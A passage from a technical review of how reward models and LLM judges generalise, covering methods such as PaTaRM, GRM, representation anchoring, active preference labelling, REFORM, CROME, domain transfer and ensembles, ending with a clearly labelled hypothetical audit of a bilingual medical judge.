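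PaTaRM, by Jian and colleagues, writes some of its own criteria. For each prompt, it combines a fixed set with new ones suited to the task, then rates each response separately. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, without any labelled ratings. During training, it rates both responses in a pair several times. A rating of the preferred response earns a reward only if it exceeds the average rating of the rejected one:

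reward = 1.2 if the lead is between 0 and 2 points, 1.4 if it is larger, and 0 otherwise

The same rule applies in reverse to the rejected response. When the researchers gave the same reward for every positive lead, the 8-billion-parameter judge's performance collapsed late in training.

The table compares PaTaRM with reward models that Jian and colleagues trained from the same base models on the same data. In the last two columns, each judge picked the best of eight responses, and GPT-4.1 compared that response with one from GPT-4.1-nano. A response picked at random would win 14.2 per cent of these comparisons when Qwen3-4B wrote the eight responses and 57.9 per cent when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

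| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | Wins, Qwen3-4B responses | Wins, GPT-4o-mini responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B reward model | 86.3% | 70.3% | 56.2% | 14.7% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 20.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-14B reward model | 89.9% | 70.9% | 56.2% | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-14B PaTaRM | 87.2% | 80.3% | 73.0% | 20.3% | 61.2% |

The reward models did better on RewardBench, but PaTaRM was 17 to 19 points more accurate on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the right answer has the plainer style. It was also clearly better at choosing among the weaker generator's responses. GPT-4.1 may share some of PaTaRM's preferences, but PaTaRM also led by 2 to 3 points on IFEval, where a program checks whether the chosen response follows the instructions.

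It is unclear how much of PaTaRM's gain comes from the criteria. On RewardBench, it averaged 80.4 per cent with only fixed criteria, 81.2 per cent with only generated ones and 81.4 per cent with both. Every version used some criteria, so the gain could come mainly from the reasoning. PaTaRM also had a first stage of supervised training on written judgments, which the reward models did not have.

Jian and colleagues tested more directly whether criteria can replace missing pairs, using instruction-following tasks that they had left out of the judge's training. They gave the judge a rubric for each task and used its scores to train a Qwen2.5-7B policy. The policy's average on IFEval rose from 40.1 to 49.2, compared with 46.7 when a Skywork reward model provided the scores. The Skywork model had a different base model and different training data, so the 2.5-point difference may not come from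 the rubrics.

Criteria are less useful when they name a quality that the judge can't identify, or when the judge applies the term differently from the annotators. The general models on WritingPreferenceBench had instructions to judge creativity, style and emotional resonance, but averaged only 53.9 per cent accuracy.

### Preserving the base model's representations

Training can also damage abilities that would have helped a judge generalise. A reward model's new head starts with random weights, and the first training steps can distort the base model's representations to suit it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, reduce this damage by keeping the original word-predicting layer and training it alongside the new head. Their method, GRM, uses

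loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

In the simplest version, the second term rewards the model for predicting the preferred response, so the method needs no extra data. The table shows results for Gemma-2B-it, trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench come from other sources. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Training method | Pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
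|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model frozen | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary reward model | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Three reward models combined | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

GRM gained more on tests from other sources than on data like its training data. Trained on 40,000 pairs, it did better on both outside tests than the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. Freezing the base model gave the worst results, so its representations need to change, but only to a limited extent.

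Representation anchoring limits that change directly. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, keep a frozen copy of the base model during training and add a penalty:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' representations of the responses

Anchoring was also tested on judges that learned from a weaker judge's labels instead of human ones. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama judge labelled HelpSteer3 pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary training made the larger judge 1.5 points more accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 4.8 points more accurate on UltraFeedback. Anchoring increased these leads to 8.2 and 7.9 points. Stopping training early or updating fewer parameters helped less. Penalising changes to the parameters gave a larger lead on UltraFeedback, 9.0 points, but only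 4.2 on the Anthropic data. The weakest anchoring penalty tested worked best.

Anchoring sometimes failed. A Qwen3-8B judge trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its much smaller teacher on the Anthropic data, and changing the penalty's strength or the anchored layer did not fix this. Across all the experiments, weak labels explained only 0.2 points of the anchored judges' average shortfall outside the training distribution. The other 5.2 points remained with the original labels, so most of the shortfall came from differences between the datasets. Anchoring adds about 14 per cent to training time but adds no time when the judge is in use. It may also preserve the base model's values, including unwanted ones.

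Another approach gives the representations more to learn. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train two heads on one base model. One learns from preference pairs, and the other predicts ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity:

loss = preference loss + squared error of the attribute ratings

If correctness and length always differ together in the pairs, a model can still learn from separate ratings to represent them as different features. The comparison with ordinary reward models is not fully matched because the ratings are extra labels, but they cover only examples already in the preference data.

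An over-optimisation test of the two-headed judge used Gemma-2B-it as both judge and policy. The judges trained on Skywork pairs, the prompts came from Unified-Feedback, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model measured true quality. The two-headed judge gave the best results in reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling with N up to 405. Using only its preference head worked about as well as averaging both heads, which suggests the ratings helped by improving the shared representations. Averaging two separately trained judges did worse in best-of-N than one ordinary reward model, because the attribute judge was weak.

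GRM's gold score fell as N grew in this experiment, although Yang and colleagues had found that GRM reduced over-optimisation. They had drawn their training pairs and test prompts from the same source. A design that resists over-optimisation on familiar prompts may therefore not do so on new ones.

### Whether strong general models still need preference training

General-purpose chat models have already had preference training as assistants, but at moderate sizes, training them further as judges still helps. PaTaRM scored 5 to 8 points higher than its prompted base models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On WritingPreferenceBench, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 13 points higher in English than the best of the 14 general-purpose models, most of which are probably much larger.

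Elsewhere the advantage of trained judges has almost disappeared. A prompted general model narrowly came first on RMGAP, and GPT-5 clearly beat FARE-20B on JudgeBench. A developer with access to a strong general model can often do without a trained judge when responses are either right or wrong, or when the criterion is easy to state and check. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may also do better on creative writing. But even a very capable model can't tell which of two good styles a particular group of readers prefers without evidence such as their labels or a description of their tastes.

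## Closing the gaps with new data and training

When a developer knows which contrast a preference dataset lacks, the fix can be simple. They can prompt one model for deliberately varied answers, add responses from newer generators, or relabel the pairs that cause an unwanted preference. The fix is harder when annotators have time to label only a few of the candidate pairs, or when nobody has noticed what is missing.

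### Choosing which pair to label next

Active learning uses the current judge to help choose which pairs annotators see next. Different selection rules can pick different pairs, even when choosing only one. In the worked example with correctness and length, 120 labels gave the judge weights of (1.386, 0). Suppose the developer can collect one more label and must choose between two pairs. One contains two correct answers of different lengths, so d = (0, 1). The other contains a short correct answer and a long wrong one, so d = (1, −1).

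| | Two correct answers | Short correct, long wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward gap | 0 | 1.386 |
| Predicted probability | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the gap | 0.094 | 0.3125 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.60 to 0.60 | 0.29 to 2.48 |
| Increase in the determinant | 2.3% | 5.0% |

Uncertainty sampling takes the pair whose predicted probability is closest to one half, which is the pair of correct answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, favour a rule from the statistics of experimental design. It takes the pairs that most increase the determinant of the total information matrix. If the calculation includes past labels, one new pair multiplies the determinant by

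1 + p(1 − p) × variance of the pair's reward gap

This rule takes the second pair. Its outcome is easier to predict, but the existing data covers it much less well.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a wide interval doesn't matter if the judge only has to rank. The interval for the second pair lies entirely above zero, so the judge can already pick the winner. They would label the first pair, whose interval includes zero. However, their guarantee assumes that no pair is an exact tie. If annotators don't care about length, no number of labels will show a preference between two equally correct answers. The second pair is still the better choice if the developer needs to know how much better the winner is, as in RLHF.

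Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using an existing reward model in place of annotators. The determinant rule produced the most accurate rankings, and its results varied least between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best, and retraining took only minutes because the judge was a small network on fixed embeddings. Comparing answers to different prompts usually made the labels more useful. It also provides information about score differences between prompts, which pairs of answers to the same prompt leave undetermined.

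A developer can also plan the labelling in advance. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how often to ask each question so that the determinant is as large as possible, then sample questions at those rates. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's data, their method did as well with 300 queries as the closest alternatives did with 1,000. The annotators were simulated using the kind of linear model the method assumes, with 36 features, so it may save fewer queries with real people.

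*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Thirty models from 12 families answered every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model estimated each answer's score and uncertainty, a rule picked two answers, and a language model labelled them. After each batch, the reward model trained on all the labels so far. The researchers then used each dataset to train a new 8-billion-parameter judge and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows gains over the base model in percentage points.

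| Pair chosen for each prompt | Answers to label | Judge's gain on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 2 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two that are each likely to be best | 2 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| The largest plausible quality gap | 2 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after scoring each | 30 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

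The researchers treat judge differences below 2 points as noise, so choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing at random. Choosing two likely winners was worse, because two strong answers often differ too little to teach the judge much. Choosing pairs with a large gap worked best, although using the information matrix alone would not lead to that choice. A likely reason is that labels on close pairs contain more errors, as Lin and colleagues found when they filtered HH-RLHF by gap size.

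Always pairing the same two Qwen models gave the best policy but by far the worst judge. A developer who checked only the policy would have chosen the least useful dataset for training a judge.

Active selection saves labels but not computation. Melikidze and colleagues had to generate 30 answers per prompt. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one uncertainty-based rule while training policies with DPO on their own newly generated responses. Each round took about 20 times as long as random selection, and the rule did not consistently improve win rate. It did prevent some collapses in a 2-billion-parameter model's general abilities. The policies had at most 7 billion parameters, and the study did not include training judges.

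Selection is therefore most worthwhile when labels are expensive, as Zhao and Jun note of medical questions that need an expert. Choosing the annotator can also help in such cases. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that pick the comparison and the person together, since the same pair can be more informative with one annotator than another. No selection rule can pick a contrast that is missing from the candidate pool, and a rule based on embeddings doesn't prioritize differences that the embeddings don't represent.

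### Searching for the judge's failures

Instead of waiting for a useful pair to turn up, a developer can search for responses that the judge misranks. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduce a method called REFORM, which has four steps:

1. Take the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on the judge.
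2. For each pair, have a policy trained on the preferences write a new good response. At every step, consider only its most probable next tokens, and choose one that lowers the judge's reward without making the text incoherent.
3. Have a second policy, trained on reversed labels, write a new bad response while the search tries to raise the reward.
4. Keep a new good response if the judge scores it below the original bad one, and a new bad response if it scores above the original good one. Add the corrected pairs to the data and retrain.

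On HH-RLHF, this increased the training set from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. That is two new pairs for every pair selected, so either almost every search succeeded or the total includes responses that failed the check in step 4.

The researchers then changed test responses by adding padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, the retrained judges lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, although they did slightly worse with capitals. On unchanged pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on HH-RLHF and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With 512 test pairs each, both drops are within sampling error.

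REFORM needs no list of suspected weaknesses, but it depends on the first policy writing good responses and the second writing bad ones. Both policies learned from the same preferences as the judge. If the correct response in those pairs was always the longer one, the first policy might write long wrong answers, and retraining would then teach the judge to prefer them. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the responses were good or bad, and they suggest asking people to label the new pairs. Without such a check, the method mainly corrects cases where the judge is wrong and the policies are right.

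### Making the missing contrast

Developers can also create new pairs and label them using an assumption instead of annotators' judgments, such as "removing a fact makes this answer worse" or "a paraphrase deserves the same score". Developers can't use these methods to discover a preference that nobody has thought of, because a person or model must already be able to describe the relevant quality.

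*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces a method called CROME. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. In the worked example, an ideal edit to correctness gives d = (1, 0), the contrast missing from all 120 pairs. CROME keeps the edited pairs that an ordinary judge gets wrong or is unsure about.

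Edits have side effects, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. CROME therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant any more, so a difference in length or polish should not affect the score. For a reward gap g, the loss on a tie is

tie loss = ½ [log(1 + e^(−g)) + log(1 + e^g)]

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points, so training pulls the two scores together.

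With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, an ordinary reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 79.1 per cent on RewardBench, and CROME scored 85.5 per cent. RRM, an earlier method that recombines existing responses into new pairs, scored 83.5 per cent. Most of CROME's advantage over RRM came from the safety items, and it did worse than RRM on the harder chat items.

CROME's lead over RRM seems to depend on which model describes the qualities. With a judge that reads both answers together, CROME led by 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits and by 2.6 points when Gemma-3-27B did. If neither model listed a quality, such as whether advice suits a Hindi speaker's circumstances, no edited pair would isolate it.

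Training for equal scores on paraphrases is simpler. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, had a language model paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2 and trained a reward model with

loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

They set α to 10. The table compares this judge with one trained without the second term, on RewardBench items and their reWordBench rewrites.

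| Part of RewardBench | Original items, ordinary | Original items, with penalty | Rewritten items, ordinary | Rewritten items, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost after rewriting on both chat sets. It also helped with rewrites that were not paraphrases, such as added quotation marks. But accuracy on the original items fell on every set, and on safety the penalised judge was less accurate even on the rewritten items. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings helped less. The penalty trains the judge to ignore wording, which is wrong when people care about wording, as in a poem or a formal letter.

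Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new preference pairs without writing any text. They represent each response as an embedding and train a small network, a variational autoencoder, to compress the embedding to 16 numbers and reconstruct it. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction produces the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary response, which keeps the original's label.

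One study started with 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and used a Skywork reward model to score the response each judge chose from 16. Expanding the data eightfold with synthetic examples that were not text raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating text instead and labelling it with a reward model gave at most 1.93. Creating the non-text examples took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for text.

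Their theory guarantees that the reward gap of a synthetic pair is at least that of the original pair, minus an allowance for the added noise and the reconstruction error. This guarantee holds only close to existing pairs, so the method can help a judge learn more reliably from a small dataset but can't supply a contrast that the dataset lacks.

### Transferring preferences from another domain

A developer may have labels in English but only unlabelled prompts and responses in Korean. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train one base model with two heads for such cases. The reward head learns from the labelled pairs. The critic head estimates the distance between the representations of the two domains, and training adjusts the base model to reduce that distance:

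loss = preference loss on the labelled domain + weight × distance between the domains

If the two domains end up with similar representations, what the reward head learned in one should also apply in the other. Transfer between languages raised accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent, and transfer from clean to noisy text raised it from 67.1 to 70.3 per cent. The largest gain, from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent, came when a judge had to generalise from a few labelled examples to the full task.

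These gains depend on people wanting the same things in both domains. If English readers prefer blunt advice and Korean readers prefer indirect advice, making the representations alike would apply the English preference to Korean answers. Similar distributions also don't guarantee that good answers in one domain have similar representations to good answers in the other. If half the answers in each domain are good, the distance between the distributions could be zero even if the good Korean answers had the same representations as the bad English ones. A developer needs at least a small labelled test set from the new domain to detect either problem.

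Meta-learning requires labels from several domains. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses it to train a reward model that can guide policies across different distributions. The method solves two nested problems. The inner one optimises a policy using the current reward model, and the outer one adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policies fit people's preferences. For a new distribution, the developer optimises a policy with the learned reward model. The method outperformed the alternatives on 22 held-out distributions in two text generation tasks. It should work best when the new domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as they differ from each other.

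### Size, variety and curation

If labels are cheap enough, a developer can collect pairs from many sources and hope they include the missing contrasts. The leading example is SynPref-40M, which supplied the 26 million curated pairs used to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 judges.

On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.1 scored 11 points higher than the judge that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on much smaller datasets. The difference can't be attributed to dataset size alone, because the new dataset also had more sources and more careful labels.

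Variety in a preference dataset matters. Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs from two Qwen models trained a much worse judge than the same number of random pairs on the same prompts. Curation can matter too. With the prompts from Skywork's earlier 80,000-pair dataset, the original pairs trained a better judge than pairs chosen by any of the automatic selection rules.

Adding pairs seems to help less when they contain no new text. RRM expanded HH-RLHF eightfold, to 340,296 pairs, by recombining existing responses. REFORM's judge was more robust on average with about a seventh as many pairs, some of which contained new responses aimed at the judge's errors. The two methods differ in more than the variety of their data, so this comparison doesn't show how many recombined pairs would match a given amount of new text. It does suggest checking whether a larger dataset adds new contrasts before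 training on it.

### Ensembles, uncertainty and deferral

Some gaps will remain, and the next best thing is to know when a verdict is unreliable. A common method is to train several judges and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble of small networks on one frozen base model, with

upper and lower bounds = average score ± β × standard deviation of the scores

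The lower bound can serve as the reward for training a pessimistic policy. But judges trained on the same data and from the same base model can all make the same mistake.

Suppose five judges train on the first 100 pairs of the worked example, where the correct answer is always longer. Their base model favours long answers, so their length weights start at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and their correctness weights start at zero. Training adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them stays the same. The five reward gaps between a short correct answer and a long wrong one are therefore −0.8, −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2.

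All five judges prefer the wrong answer. The standard deviation across them is only 0.16, so the ensemble looks certain even though the data contains no information about this comparison. Training each judge on a different random subset would not help, because every subset lacks the same information. Adding a judge whose base model starts with weights (1, 0) would help, since its reward gap is +1. The developer could use its disagreement as a reason to check the comparison, though not to determine which judge is right. Eisenstein and colleagues found more disagreement among judges with different pretraining, although even those sometimes shared errors.

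When a verdict is too uncertain, the judge can defer to a stronger judge or a person, as in the cascade that sends half of the pairs to GPT-4. Deferral is worthwhile when

(judge's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of a review

If a wrong verdict costs as much as ten reviews and the reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the developer should defer to the reviewer whenever the judge's error rate exceeds 15 per cent. That rate is hard to estimate. The judge's own confidence is least reliable where its training data lacked the relevant contrast, so the developer should measure error rates separately for each kind of comparison.

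### An audit of a medical judge in two languages

In this hypothetical example, a judge compares answers to medical questions in English and Hindi. Its developer has mostly English preference pairs and wants to know which verdicts to trust. All the numbers are invented.

The developer starts by asking clinicians which differences between answers could affect a patient. The clinicians name four: the right dose, the right level of urgency, accuracy when the wrong answer is longer, and whether the advice fits the medicines and services available locally. With two languages, this gives eight cells to check.

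Next, a language model tags how the two answers in each training pair differ, and clinicians check a sample of the tags. A pair counts towards the dose cell only if the answers differ in dose but are otherwise similar, so that the preference label reflects the dose and not some other difference.

Clinicians who speak the relevant language then write and label 200 new test pairs per cell. The developer uses the 15 per cent error limit from the cost calculation, so a cell passes if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy is at least 85 per cent.

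| Contrast | Language | Training pairs | Test accuracy | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong dose | English | 1,800 | 93% | 89–96% | Use the judge |
| Right or wrong dose | Hindi | 40 | 71% | 64–77% | Try transfer; defer for now |
| Right or wrong urgency | English | 900 | 94% | 90–97% | Use the judge |
| Right or wrong urgency | Hindi | 25 | 89% | 84–93% | Test more pairs |
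| Short correct, long wrong | English | 60 | 64% | 57–70% | Create pairs; defer for now |
| Short correct, long wrong | Hindi | 0 | 52% | 45–59% | Create pairs; defer for now |
| Fits local services or not | English | 300 | 90% | 85–93% | Use the judge |
| Fits local services or not | Hindi | 0 | 55% | 48–62% | Collect pairs; defer for now |

The Hindi urgency cell has few training pairs but almost passes, probably because the skill carries over from English. It needs a more precise test before the developer pays for training data. If accuracy stays at 89 per cent on 600 test pairs, the interval narrows to 86–91 per cent and the cell passes.

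A clinician can translate the Hindi test pairs about doses into English. If accuracy rises to about 93 per cent, the errors come from the language rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. Domain-invariant training is then a reasonable next step, because the right dose doesn't depend on the language. If accuracy stays near 71 per cent, the Hindi questions may be harder, and reference material on doses may help more.

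Transfer is a poor choice for local services, where the right answer differs between the two groups of users. Hindi-speaking clinicians have to supply the preference pairs for this topic. Their time is scarce, so the developer can use the determinant rule to choose among candidate pairs, after checking that the embeddings distinguish suitable local advice from unsuitable advice.

A language model can create the pairs with long wrong answers by shortening correct answers and inserting a medical error into the long versions. A clinician should confirm each label, since a shortened answer may have lost an important warning. The linear example gives a rough idea of how many pairs to make. If people choose the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, the variance of the gap is about 6.25 / n for n pairs with this contrast. With about 83 pairs, the lower end of the interval for that probability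 would be 70 per cent. A real judge has far more than two features to learn, so the developer might start with several hundred pairs in each language and test again.

Until then, the developer has to choose which pairs to send to a clinician using only what is visible before anyone knows the right answer. The system can recognise a Hindi question about a dose, but not that the longer of two answers is wrong. It would therefore send the clinician every pair with a large difference in length, including many that the judge would have ranked correctly. A stronger judge can rank some of these pairs instead of the clinician if it passes the same test cells.

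After retraining, the developer should retest all eight cells with new pairs, because a correction for length could make the judge favour short answers that leave out a warning.
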